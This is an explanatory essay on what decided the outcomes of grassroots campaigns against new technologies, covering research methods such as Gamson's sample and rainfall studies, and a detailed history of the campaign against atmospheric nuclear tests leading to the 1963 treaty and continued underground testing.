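# What decided the outcomes of past grassroots campaigns against emerging technologies

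## How to tell what decided a campaign's outcome

Grassroots campaigns against emerging technologies are organised efforts by people outside government and industry to change what governments and companies do with a new technology. Since the Second World War, they have opposed weapons, aircraft, power stations, crops and, most recently, artificial intelligence. Their results have varied widely, and larger campaigns have not always done better. The Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom had a few thousand members, and its side won in 1971 when the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner. A decade later, the campaign to freeze the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals had majority support in American polls and filled Central Park, but the United States kept building and testing warheads.

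Campaigns against four technologies cover most of the range of outcomes. Campaigners began to demand an end to nuclear test explosions in the 1950s, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere but continued underground. The United States ended public funding for supersonic airliners, while Britain and France brought theirs, Concorde, into service. American farmers widely adopted genetically modified crops, whose DNA scientists have altered directly, in the same years that European governments stopped approving new ones. Campaigners have sought an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision, since 2013, but states had not agreed on a treaty banning them by the end of 2025.

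Whether the campaigners were right about any of these technologies is a separate question from why they won or lost, because a campaign can succeed or fail whether its scientific case is weak or strong.

### What counts as an outcome

A campaign's outcome is what happened to the technology or the rules on it. Establishing the outcome requires finding out what the campaigners demanded, what the people in power granted, and how long those concessions lasted.

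A campaign can fail to win its demand and still benefit the people it represents. The Townsend movement, founded in 1934, demanded $200 a month for Americans aged 60 or over, funded by a sales tax. Congress never enacted the plan, but the movement had some influence on the Social Security Act of 1935, so it did rather well if judged by what old people received. How long a gain lasts also matters, because governments can take it back. The American scholars Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that authorities make concessions to quiet disorder and withdraw them once it subsides. Giugni (2008), in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, judged this thesis still unsettled after many attempts to test it.

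"Success" is also hard to define because members of a movement seldom share a single goal, as Giugni (1994) pointed out in *The outcomes of social movements*. The same law can look like a victory to some of them and a defeat to others. The 1963 treaty pleased people who feared fallout far more than it pleased people who wanted disarmament. Giugni also discussed the distinction between preventing a new disadvantage and winning a new advantage. Opponents of an airliner or a crop are mostly trying to prevent something, so they may need only one refusal at a veto point, a place in a decision process where a single actor or a minority can block the result. Campaigners for a treaty, by contrast, need many governments to agree.

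### Four factors and their rivals

Explanations of why a campaign won or lost usually draw on some mixture of coalition breadth, framing, elite allies and timing.

Coalition breadth is the number of kinds of groups, with different interests, that back the same demand. A farmers' union, a church and a consumer association make a broader coalition than three environmental groups, even if the three have more members. Framing is the choice of which harm, victim and culprit a campaign emphasizes in public. Opponents of nuclear tests, for example, could talk about the arms race or about radioactive strontium in children's milk. An elite ally is a person with official power, expert standing or market power who takes up the campaign's demand, such as a senator, a Nobel laureate or the head of a supermarket chain.

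Timing includes both the stage of the decision and any trigger event. A project is easier to stop before it has factories, employees and customers. A trigger event is a sudden event that makes a risk vivid to the public, even if it has no logical connection to the technology. For example, mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification, but European shoppers came to distrust official assurances about food because of it, just as modified crops arrived.

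There is less evidence about some of these factors than their popularity suggests. Fuller (2005), in *What Works?*, a survey of research on nonviolent action, found plenty of work on how movements frame their messages but very little on whether framing affects the result. One exception was a study of organisations of homeless people, in which every successful group had clearly stated both the cause of the problem and a solution. Fuller found more research on allies. In a comparison of American states that voted on the Equal Rights Amendment, powerful allies, the strength of the opposition and public opinion all affected ratification, and the movement also had an independent effect.

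Other explanations compete with the four factors and give protesters little role. A technology may cost too much, or customers may not want it. Military rivalry may keep a weapon in development whatever the public thinks. Leaders who sign a ban may have wanted it already and found the protest convenient. But the campaign itself sometimes contributes to these causes. Protest can delay a project until its costs become too high, or frighten retailers so that demand disappears. Finding that a project ended because of its cost therefore doesn't establish who or what raised that cost.

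### Counterfactual influence

A campaign's counterfactual influence is how much it raised the probability of an outcome compared with no campaign. Suppose a government had a 40 per cent chance of banning a technology without protest and a 60 per cent chance with it. The campaign's influence is then 20 percentage points. If a hundred countries were in this position, sixty would ban the technology, and forty of those would have done so anyway, assuming protest never stops a government from passing a ban it would otherwise have passed. So when a ban follows a protest, there is a one in three chance that the campaign made the difference, though its participants will naturally remember the ban as their victory.

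A campaign can also lose despite having a large influence. One that raises the chance of a ban from 5 to 35 per cent has an influence of 30 percentage points, more than the campaign in the first example, but will still lose about two times in three.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the protest, so the 40 per cent in the example is always an estimate. Other social forces, a wider wave of protest or reform-minded politicians might have produced the same change, and Giugni concedes that no method can rule this out for certain. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, attributes much of the difficulty to the number of causes influencing the same decision at once, including interest groups, public opinion, the press and political parties.

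Statistical controls can hide a campaign's influence. The sociologist Paul Burstein argued that the apparent effect of protest on policy shrinks or disappears once researchers control for public opinion. This would be strong evidence against protest's influence if protest and public opinion were independent. But if a campaign changed the law by changing public opinion, the adjustment removes the influence the researcher set out to measure. Giugni distinguishes this indirect route from a direct one, in which a movement influences policymakers without help, and a joint one, in which a strong movement gets results only when it also has allies or a favourable public.

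### Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known attempt to compare many protest groups rather than study just one is *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) by the American sociologist William Gamson. He randomly sampled 53 "challenging groups", a large share of them trade unions, from the hundreds active in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and recorded what became of each.

He measured success by acceptance and new advantages. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate spokesman for the people it claimed to represent. It won new advantages if those people gained something during the challenge or soon after. He called the outcome a full response if a group won both, co-optation if it won only acceptance, preemption if it won only new advantages, and collapse if it won neither. By Fuller's account, 49 per cent of the groups won most or all of the new advantages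 they sought.

Groups did better if they had a single demand, rewarded members for taking part, or had a centralised, bureaucratic organisation and no internal split. Groups that tried to replace their opponents, as revolutionaries do, did badly. Groups that used violence tended to succeed, while groups that were victims of it tended to fail, and this result drew much of the attention. The historical period made little difference, although political crises seemed to affect results.

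Critics objected to Gamson's method. He had mostly compared one characteristic at a time in simple tables, which cannot separate the effect of, say, centralisation from that of modest goals. His groups were also not independent, since one group's victory could help or hurt the next. Because he published his data, others could reanalyse them. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, examined many characteristics together and found that groups with many strong alliances did better than groups fighting alone, while violence added little to the prediction. In Giugni's summary of their results, the number of alliances was the second most important factor, after not aiming to displace the opponent. This is the closest the early literature comes to direct evidence that coalition breadth matters, though the number of alliances does not exactly measure how many different interests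 a coalition includes.

Jack Goldstone went furthest in his 1980 reanalysis, finding that organisation and tactics had no effect on success and that groups tended to win when a broad national crisis arrived. Several later reanalyses supported Gamson. All these conclusions are tentative, because competent researchers disagreed so widely about the same 53 cases, and none of the cases is later than 1945. Still, the dispute identifies the main alternatives. Success may depend largely on what campaigners do, as Gamson concluded, or mostly on whether they are active when a crisis arrives, as Goldstone did.

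### Rain on the day of the protest

Some newer research uses rain to estimate the effect of protests, much as a clinical trial uses random assignment. Large protests happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so simply comparing places with large and small protests can mistake existing support for an effect of the protests. Rain keeps people at home, and once researchers account for how often it rains in each place, whether it rains on the day of a protest is close to random.

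*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to the Tea Party, an American conservative movement. On 15 April 2009, between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined its rallies in more than 500 places. Rain roughly halved local attendance. In the 2010 congressional elections, the Republican vote was higher in counties that had stayed dry, by about one per cent of the whole population, or about twelve extra votes for every extra protester. Of the 24 congressional votes that a conservative lobby group scored that year, representatives of dry districts cast about one more on the conservative side. Democratic incumbents in those districts were also nine percentage points more likely to retire.

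As a check, Madestam and colleagues repeated the calculation with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, when there were no rallies. None of those dates produced a combined effect as large. Rain on the day of the rallies also did not predict the results of the 2008 election, which it would have done if rainy and dry counties had differed politically before the rallies.

The method has serious critics, however. It works only if rain affects the vote solely through the protest. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2025) reviews 289 studies, lists 194 possible violations of this assumption, and shows that rain's other effects are often strong enough to overturn published results. Neighbouring counties also share their weather, so a thousand wet counties provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials. In simulations reported in *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015), standard tests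 detected nonexistent effects in up to 99 per cent of cases. The Tea Party study addresses the problem of shared weather fairly well by using other dates, but it is less successful at ruling out rain's other effects. The study notes that sunshine may have brought more press coverage as well as more protesters.

Other studies of this kind vary in quality. *Do protests work?*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers five of them. Its author discloses having donated to PauseAI US, which organises protests against AI development, and wanting to find that protests work. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests fails the test with other dates, because rain also appeared to shift votes in six of nine periods without the protests. A study of the first Earth Day, in April 1970, passes the test. It found that where rain fell that day, people were less inclined years later to support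 environmental spending, and the rate of birth defects in the 1980s was higher. The review puts 90 per cent confidence on the claim that protests work in some contexts, but leaves open how far the result generalises.

Rainfall studies are hard to apply to campaigns against a technology. They compare hundreds of counties to measure the effect of a somewhat larger crowd. The 1963 test ban and the 1971 cancellation of an airliner were each one decision by one government or a handful of them, so there is no similar set of cases to compare. Evidence that protest shifts votes makes it more believable that protest can shift such decisions, but it does not show whether protest did so in these two cases. Animal Charity Evaluators, in *Better for Animals*, likewise found too little evidence to conclude that protests reliably secure laws or corporate commitments.

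### Paired comparison and the campaigns nobody remembers

For single large decisions, the most useful tool is the paired comparison. The researcher compares a campaign that won with one that lost against the same technology in a different place or period, or with a different demand. Examples include the campaigns against supersonic airliners in the United States and against Concorde, against genetically modified crops in Europe and in America, and against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and underground. If no campaign against the technology has won, as with autonomous weapons, the researcher has to use a similar campaign against another weapon for comparison, such as the one that led to the 1997 landmine treaty.

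A factor that was equally strong in two campaigns cannot by itself explain why their results differed. *The Efficacy Of Protest* applies this reasoning to four campaigns by an animal rights group in Seattle, against hunting, circuses, animal experiments and fur shops. The organisation, tactics and political setting were similar across the four but the results differed, so the study looks for an explanation in culture and identity.

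A factor that differs between two cases may not have caused their different outcomes. Europe and America differ in their courts, farms, newspapers and eating habits as well as in their protest movements, so comparing the two cannot show which difference mattered. Giugni recommends combining comparison with detailed histories that follow a campaign through time. If a minister had decided on a ban before the marches began, the marches did not cause the decision. One campaign in a comparison can also affect the other. After nuclear tests moved underground, fallout alarmed the public less, and the next campaign could not rely on that alarm.

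The choice of which campaigns to study can also create a false pattern. Animal Charity Evaluators observe that case studies favour protests that were noteworthy, large or successful. Suppose eighty campaigns have broad coalitions and twenty have narrow ones, and one in ten succeeds in each group. Eight broad campaigns and two narrow ones will succeed. A historian who studies only those ten will find that four out of five had broad coalitions and may conclude that breadth helps campaigns win, even though it makes no difference in this example.

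Comparing each win with a loss removes part of this bias. Gamson's random sample removed more, because obscure groups were as likely to be selected as famous ones. Nobody has drawn a comparable sample of campaigns against technologies. Even the losing campaigns in the pairs above were large enough to leave a record. The pairs omit campaigns that folded after a few meetings, some of which may have had sensible frames and well-chosen allies.

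## The campaign against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1954–1963

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a history based on declassified American documents. Campaigners in many countries demanded that the tests stop. The 1963 treaty partly met that demand by banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and the three governments have kept to it ever since.

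### Fallout and strontium-90

A nuclear explosion turns the bomb, and any soil or coral it touches, into radioactive dust and gas. The heavier particles fall within hours, mostly downwind. A hydrogen bomb also throws finer particles so high that they circle the earth for months or years before coming down, often in rain. This material, called fallout, could contaminate a dairy farm in Missouri after a test in the Pacific.

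Fallout contains more than a hundred radioactive substances, but strontium-90 alarmed the public most. Strontium is chemically similar to calcium, so it follows calcium through the food chain. Cows that eat contaminated grass pass strontium into their milk, and children who drink the milk absorb the strontium into their bones and teeth. Children absorb more than adults because their skeletons are still growing. Strontium-90 has a half-life of 28.7 years (Mangano, 2011, *Incisors in the heartland*), so it can give off radiation inside the body long after a test. That radiation reaches the bone marrow, where blood cells form.

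Baby teeth are useful for measuring this exposure because they take in most of their calcium before birth and in infancy and change little afterwards. The strontium in a tooth therefore indicates how much the child was absorbing while the tooth formed.

Strontium-90 also let campaigners present American children as victims of the arms race. Opponents had been warning about a war that might never happen, but fallout was already in children's milk, some of it from American tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency responsible for making and testing the bombs, denied that the tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

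### From Bravo to the SANE advertisement

On 28 February 1954 (1 March at the test site in the Pacific), the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb in a test code-named Bravo. The testers expected an explosion equal to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Military analysts calculated that fallout had made about 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life. The fallout also reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the fishermen later died, at least partly because of the radiation.

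Bravo was a trigger event, though its effect varied greatly between countries. In Japan, women started a petition against nuclear weapons that 32 million people eventually signed, according to *The Power of Protest* (Wittner, 2004). The Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. Americans were less alarmed. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989), a study of more than 500 opinion surveys, reports that 71 per cent of respondents in a Gallup poll that April wanted the remaining hydrogen bomb tests to go ahead. President Dwight Eisenhower promised not to build bigger hydrogen bombs, appointed a disarmament adviser and agreed to scientific studies of fallout. But he considered a test ban in June 1954 and rejected it.

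The issue reached American voters in 1956. According to Wittner's *Looking Back*, Norman Cousins, editor of the widely read magazine *Saturday Review*, helped persuade the Democratic presidential candidate, Adlai Stevenson, to campaign for a halt to testing. Stevenson did not make clear that the Soviet Union would have to stop too. Eisenhower attacked the proposal as a one-sided concession without inspections, and he won 41 states.

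Scientists then took up the demand. In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling, already a Nobel laureate, worked with two colleagues to draft an appeal against testing. According to Common Dreams (2013), 11,000 scientists eventually signed it. Pauling predicted that the tests already carried out would cause a million early deaths and serious defects in 200,000 newborn children, as Foreign Policy In Focus recounts. Whether or not these numbers were accurate, the Atomic Energy Commission could no longer present its reassurances as the settled view of experts.

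On 15 November 1957 the new National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) placed an advertisement in the *New York Times* and other newspapers. Cousins wrote it, and 48 prominent Americans signed it. They asked all countries to suspend tests immediately, arguing that a halt would end radioactive contamination and provide "a place to begin on the larger question of armaments ...".

### The moratorium of 1958–1961

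At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests, which put pressure on the American government to do the same. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to continue testing. The secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, asked advisers in April whether better weapons were worth "the moral isolation of the United States". Eisenhower told weapons scientists that the country could not allow itself to be "crucified on a cross of atoms".

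Leaders said these things in private, to people who mostly favoured testing, so these remarks are better evidence of the pressure of public opinion than later speeches or memoirs. But Eisenhower also had other reasons to halt testing. In March 1958 a panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had reported that the United States would be ahead of the Soviet Union in nearly every size of weapon by the end of the year. A halt would therefore come at a good time militarily. The panel also thought that a ban could be policed. That summer, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a system of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

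On 22 August, the day after the scientists finished their report, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban began on 31 October, and the moratorium that followed lasted almost three years.

Graham finds that most American voters supported continued testing, and cites two earlier studies that credit foreign opinion with changing the State Department's position. Protest abroad probably had more effect than protest at home in 1958, because Dulles feared losing allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain.

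The negotiators then could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted the right to send inspectors to the site of a suspicious tremor. The Soviets saw inspectors as likely spies. The talks came close to an agreement in early 1960, but in May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane and relations worsened. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere. President John F. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later.

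### The Baby Tooth Survey

In March 1958, scientists and other residents of St. Louis, Missouri, founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. According to the Missouri Encyclopedia, its 185 founding members included 36 doctors, nine Christian ministers and three rabbis, and just over half the members were women. That August the biochemist Herman Kalckar proposed in the journal *Nature* that scientists around the world collect baby teeth to measure children's exposure to fallout. Within months the committee began a collection in St. Louis, which the physician Louise Zibold Reiss directed.

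Volunteers distributed forms through schools, libraries, churches and dentists, and advertised on children's television programmes. Parents supplied information about the child with each tooth, and the child received a button that read "I Gave My Tooth to Science". The volunteers had collected tens of thousands of teeth by 1961, when a laboratory began work at Washington University's dental school. The US Public Health Service helped pay for the laboratory, where technicians crushed the teeth and measured their radioactivity with a Geiger counter.

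Reiss published the first results in *Science* in November 1961 and reported that strontium-90 had increased in children born in the early 1950s. In 1963 the survey's organisers announced a thirtyfold increase since 1951. Later results suggested that the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had fifty times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. By the end of the project, around 1970, the volunteers had collected more than 300,000 teeth.

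The survey of children's teeth established that fallout was getting into children, but it did not investigate whether any of them became ill. This omission mattered less to the campaign than it might have in a scientific dispute, because parents who had mailed a child's tooth to a laboratory wanted a low result whether or not they understood the arms race.

### Women Strike for Peace

The Soviet tests of 1961 also led to a new organisation, Women Strike for Peace. On 22 September Dagmar Wilson held a small meeting at her home in Washington, and she and her friends used telephone trees and chain letters to call women to a one-day strike for peace. On 1 November, two days after the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, women demonstrated across the United States under the slogan "End the Arms Race—Not the Human Race". *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) gives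 the usual estimate of 50,000 women in 60 cities, but the number came from the organisers, and Amy Swerdlow, the movement's historian and a former member, could not confirm it.

Many of the strikers also belonged to SANE and found its male leaders too slow. They presented themselves as ordinary housewives, wore hats and white gloves to demonstrations, brought their children and used the slogan "Pure Milk Not Poison". Some called for boycotts of fresh milk and explained how to use powdered milk instead. The strikers visited members of Congress constantly, and in 1962 fifty of the women, including Coretta Scott King, went to Geneva to lobby the disarmament negotiators.

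The public image of Women Strike for Peace protected it from accusations of communism, which had badly damaged other peace groups. In December 1962 the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned 14 of its leaders. Supporters filled the room with children and handed roses to the witnesses. One witness, Blanche Posner, told the congressmen that mothers putting breakfast on the table saw strontium-90 as well as milk. The group also kept no membership list that the committee could seize. The hearing made the congressmen look foolish and left the group stronger.

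Even so, the women had not achieved their main aim. Kennedy had told his National Security Council in November 1961 that he doubted the United States could ever test in Nevada again, "for domestic political reasons", but he resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. The campaign had much the same demand, framing and coalition in April 1962 as in the summer of 1963, so these factors alone cannot explain why it failed the first time and succeeded the second.

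### Norman Cousins between Kennedy and Khrushchev

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war. The following month Cousins, by then co-chairman of SANE, met Kennedy at the White House. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations between the Vatican and Moscow, and Cousins asked whether Kennedy also wanted to send a message. Kennedy wanted him to convince Khrushchev that the United States sought peaceful relations and that a test ban was an important step towards them.

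Cousins spent more than three hours alone with Khrushchev in December. Khrushchev said he would meet Kennedy "more than halfway" and wanted to conclude a test ban right away. Five days later, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter about the ban, with proposals that delighted the president.

The two sides soon disagreed over the number of inspections. Khrushchev believed that the Americans would accept between two and four a year, and had persuaded his Soviet colleagues to agree to two or three. Kennedy's government then asked for more. It regarded eight to ten as sufficient, and Kennedy was privately willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev, who had used up political support at home to make his offer, felt betrayed.

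On 12 March 1963 Kennedy met Cousins again, for 80 minutes, and asked him to go back to Khrushchev. Cousins visited Khrushchev at his country house in April and found him angry and suspicious. After six hours, Khrushchev accepted that the dispute had been "an honest misunderstanding", but he told Cousins that the next move was Kennedy's.

When Cousins returned, he urged Kennedy to offer the Soviet people a completely new approach and an end to the Cold War. On 30 April he sent Kennedy a written proposal for a major speech, and Kennedy had him discuss it with Theodore Sorensen, the president's main speechwriter. Sorensen drew on a draft by Cousins. On 10 June, at American University in Washington, Kennedy said that total war made no sense in the nuclear age. He announced that he had halted American atmospheric tests and that high-level negotiations would begin in Moscow. Khrushchev called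 it the best speech by any president since Franklin Roosevelt, and his government broadcast a full translation.

Cousins probably made a treaty in 1963 somewhat more likely, and he may have brought it forward. Much of the evidence for his conversations comes from his own 1972 memoir, but his written proposal to Kennedy survives in Sorensen's papers, and two members of the administration supported the view that he was important. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote that the April meeting "helped to make history". Arthur Schlesinger, a White House aide, thought that the State Department would never have proposed the speech. But Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, were also exchanging secret messages, and Burr and Montford credit these messages, followed by the speech, with breaking the deadlock. The three governments had also arranged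 the Moscow talks before Kennedy spoke, so the speech cannot have caused the talks, though it could have improved them.

It is also debatable how much of Cousins's influence came from the movement. He had access to the president as the editor of a national magazine and to Khrushchev as a messenger from the pope. Wittner acknowledges this, but argues that Cousins had more influence because he helped lead a large disarmament movement.

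### From Moscow to the Senate

The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, reached an agreement in Moscow on 25 July, after less than two weeks of talks. Ministers from the three countries signed the treaty on 5 August. It still needed the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators could block it.

Kennedy set up a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to promote the treaty, with Cousins as its chief organiser. On 7 August the president met its main members and told them they had a hard job ahead. The committee brought together peace groups, religious leaders, trade unionists, business executives and Nobel laureates. Cousins planned its work with the White House and debated the physicist Edward Teller, the treaty's best-known scientific opponent, on television. The Federation of American Scientists ran its own campaign, asking members to visit and write to their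 senators (FAS, *Nuclear Test Ban Special*, 1963).

This was a broad coalition, but it may have arrived after the result was fairly safe. NZPA-Reuter reported in *Test Ban Treaty* (29 July) that officials predicted between 80 and 83 votes in favour, with a hard core of about 20 senators against. The administration had an interest in sounding confident, and its estimate may have assumed a vigorous campaign. Still, officials made the estimate nine days before the committee met Kennedy, and it was almost exactly right.

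Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In April they had argued that the United States needed to test "in all environments" to stay ahead, and their opposition in Senate hearings would probably have defeated the treaty. They accepted it after the White House agreed to continue underground testing, remain ready to resume atmospheric tests and improve the detection of Soviet tests. Kennedy assured senators that the government would expand its detection facilities and that the treaty did not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in the country's defence. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*, he agreed shortly before the debate opened on 9 September to reassure Congress about continued atomic development.

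On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. More than a hundred countries eventually signed it. France and China refused, and China continued testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

### What Americans told the pollsters

The best-known polls on testing seem to show large swings in American opinion. The Gallup figures below come from the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers' *American Public Supports Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*. The July 1963 figures come from Harris (1963), *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, published a week before the Moscow talks.

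| Poll | Subject of the question | For (%) | Against (%) | Unsure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April 1957 | The United States stopping tests if all other nations, including Russia, agreed to stop | 64 | 28 | 8 |
| Gallup, April 1958 | The United States stopping tests, with no mention of other nations | 28 | 60 | 11 |
| Harris, July 1963 | A test-ban agreement with the Russians | 73 | 17 | 10 |
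| Gallup, August 1963 | Senate approval of the partial ban | 61 | 18 | 21 |

Americans' support for stopping nuclear tests appears to fall by 36 percentage points between 1957 and 1958, but the pollsters had changed the question. In 1957 they asked about stopping along with every other country, and in 1958 they asked about the United States stopping, without mentioning the Soviets. The Soviet Union had also launched the first satellite between the two polls, which might have frightened Americans into wanting more tests.

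In a survey from March 1955, support for ending hydrogen bomb tests depended heavily on whether other countries would stop too. Eighty per cent of respondents wanted the United States to continue its tests, and only 15 per cent wanted it to stop. The interviewers then asked the 80 per cent about an agreement by all countries, including Russia, to end the tests, and 62 per cent of them, about half of the whole sample, thought it a good idea. If the 15 per cent who already wanted to stop would also have welcomed an agreement, as Graham assumes, about 65 per cent of the sample supported a mutual ban.

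Most of the public supported a test ban in 1963, but some of that support was conditional. In Harris's poll, 73 per cent approved of an agreement, 47 per cent without reservations and 26 per cent with conditions, mostly that Russia keep its word or accept inspections. In the same poll, 82 per cent approved of Kennedy's decision to resume testing in 1961. Gallup's interviewers put their August question only to the 77 per cent who had heard of the treaty. Graham reports that 63 per cent of this group were for it and 17 per cent against, or about 49 and 13 per cent of all adults. *Public Opinion and the Test Ban Treaty* (Terchek, 1970) cites another survey in which about 13 per cent were opposed and nearly half of women had no opinion or had not heard of the treaty.

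These figures contradict a popular story about the Citizens Committee. A Common Dreams article, drawing on a 2008 book by James Douglass, states that polls in August 1963 found 80 per cent of the public against the treaty, and that the committee reversed this in little more than a month. It names no pollster. Harris had found 17 per cent opposed in July, and Gallup found about the same in August. The 80 per cent may have started as a count of letters to Congress, which tend to come from people with the strongest feelings, but this is only a guess. Without that figure, there is no sign that the committee transformed public opinion, though it may have kept wavering senators from changing sides.

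### Did children's teeth persuade Kennedy?

Accounts of the Baby Tooth Survey often give it a large share of the credit for the treaty. The survey is very unlikely to have contributed to Eisenhower's halt, although the Missouri Encyclopedia suggests that it probably did. Eisenhower announced the halt in August 1958, the month Kalckar published his proposal, and the laboratory did not open until 1961.

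Kennedy's case is less clear, but according to the JFK Library he had supported a test ban since 1956, two years before the survey began. The announcement of a thirtyfold increase came in 1963, shortly before the treaty. It may have influenced him, but the timing alone does not establish this. The survey contributed most directly to policy when Eric Reiss, a physician and Louise Reiss's husband, presented its results to the Senate in support of the treaty, which Kennedy already favored.

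The tooth survey may have had a more indirect effect, by giving other campaigners solid evidence for their claims about milk and keeping fallout in the news. Kennedy told the public in July 1963 that the treaty would end tests which had "so alarmed mankind". But the survey was one of many sources of that alarm, and nobody has shown that he would have acted differently without it.

### Rival explanations

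Several causes of the treaty had little to do with campaigners. After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to reduce the risk of war. Kennedy also feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and he particularly wanted to stop China from getting them. Khrushchev worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons, and Harriman thought Khrushchev also hoped to use the treaty to isolate China, with which he was quarrelling. The negotiators left out underground tests, so they no longer had to agree on inspections.

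The exemption for underground tests explains the treaty's form much better than its date. Eisenhower had proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere in April 1959, and the Americans made similar offers in 1961 and 1962, but Khrushchev rejected the idea until the late spring of 1963. Kennedy had his own reasons to accept a partial ban, since a private count in May 1963 had found that a complete ban would fall ten votes short in the Senate.

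The missile crisis fits the timing better. It came between the campaign's failure in April 1962 and its success in 1963, and it gave Khrushchev a reason to reconsider. But it did not lead straight to an agreement, since the talks were stuck again by early 1963. It also does not explain why two frightened leaders turned to a test ban in particular. They did so partly because their governments had been negotiating one since 1958, in response to pressure that campaigners had helped create.

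The campaign may also have influenced Kennedy's own wish for a treaty, since he came to support a ban in the year that Stevenson, with Cousins's encouragement, made it an election issue. Proposals from inside the government had achieved little before the public controversy. The scientist Vannevar Bush proposed a ban on hydrogen bomb tests to President Harry Truman's government in 1952, and Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a moratorium to Eisenhower in February 1954, just before Bravo. Both presidents turned them down.

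Graham accepts that public opinion mattered but doubts that fear of fallout did. Only 10 per cent of Harris's respondents gave reducing fallout as their reason for supporting an agreement, and in other surveys between 1958 and 1963 the share was mostly between 10 and 20 per cent. Support for a mutual ban was already high in 1955, before SANE existed. Graham concludes that the campaigners chose the wrong argument and might have won a complete ban if they had emphasized that the Soviets would also have to stop testing. Graham's argument is a serious objection to the idea that framing won the treaty. It is less convincing about the campaigners' mistakes, because SANE's first advertisement did call on all countries to stop testing, and the Senate and the dispute over inspections would still have stood in the way of a complete ban.

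American polls also don't measure the foreign opinion that worried Dulles in 1958. People close to Kennedy gave protest much more credit than Graham does. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said that SANE, Women Strike for Peace and Pauling had done more to persuade Kennedy than the arms controllers inside the government. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, thought the treaty was mainly due to world opinion. Wiesner wanted a ban and may have given his allies too much credit, but both men saw the decision being made.

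The campaign probably made the most difference to the 1958 moratorium, when leaders privately named hostile opinion as a reason to stop testing. It probably made the least difference to the Senate vote, whose outcome officials had predicted before the Citizens Committee began its work. Its influence on the treaty itself was somewhere in between. Without the campaign, Kennedy and Khrushchev might still have looked for an agreement after the Cuban missile crisis, but they would have been less likely to have a half-negotiated test ban to return to.

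## Nuclear testing underground after 1963

The 1963 treaty did not limit how many nuclear weapons the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain could test underground, and all three kept testing until the early 1990s. Campaigners had demanded an end to all nuclear tests, and they waited almost thirty years for the three countries to stop testing underground.

### Counting the tests

In April 1970 the journalist I. F. Stone telephoned the Atomic Energy Commission and asked how many tests each side had carried out before and after the treaty. He published the answers the following month in The New York Review of Books. The commission gave figures only for tests it had announced. It also refused to call a Soviet explosion a test unless radioactive material had escaped into the air, and listed the others as "seismic signals". Both governments published much fuller lists in the 1990s.

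| Country and source | Before the treaty | After the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Atomic Energy Commission, 1970 | 98 | 210 (to April 1970) |
| United States, later lists | more than 300 | about 700 (to 1992) |
| Soviet Union, Atomic Energy Commission, 1970 | 126 | 3, plus 35 "seismic signals" (to April 1970) |
| Soviet Union, later lists | about 220 | almost 500 (to 1990) |

The 1963 treaty moved nuclear testing underground without reducing it much. Stone concluded that the United States had tested more than twice as often in the seven years since the treaty as in the eighteen years before it, but later lists contradict this because they contain three times as many early American tests. They show that the United States averaged fewer than 20 tests a year before the treaty and about 25 a year afterwards, until it stopped at a total of 1,054 (Losey, 2025, *Experts*). It never again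 tested as often as it had in 1962.

### Stone's case against the treaty

Stone had welcomed the treaty at first. "Peace has broken out, and hope leaps up again," he wrote in September 1963 (quoted in Boyer 1984, *From Activism to Apathy*). By 1970 he thought the peace movement's greatest victory had mainly benefited the armed forces and their suppliers.

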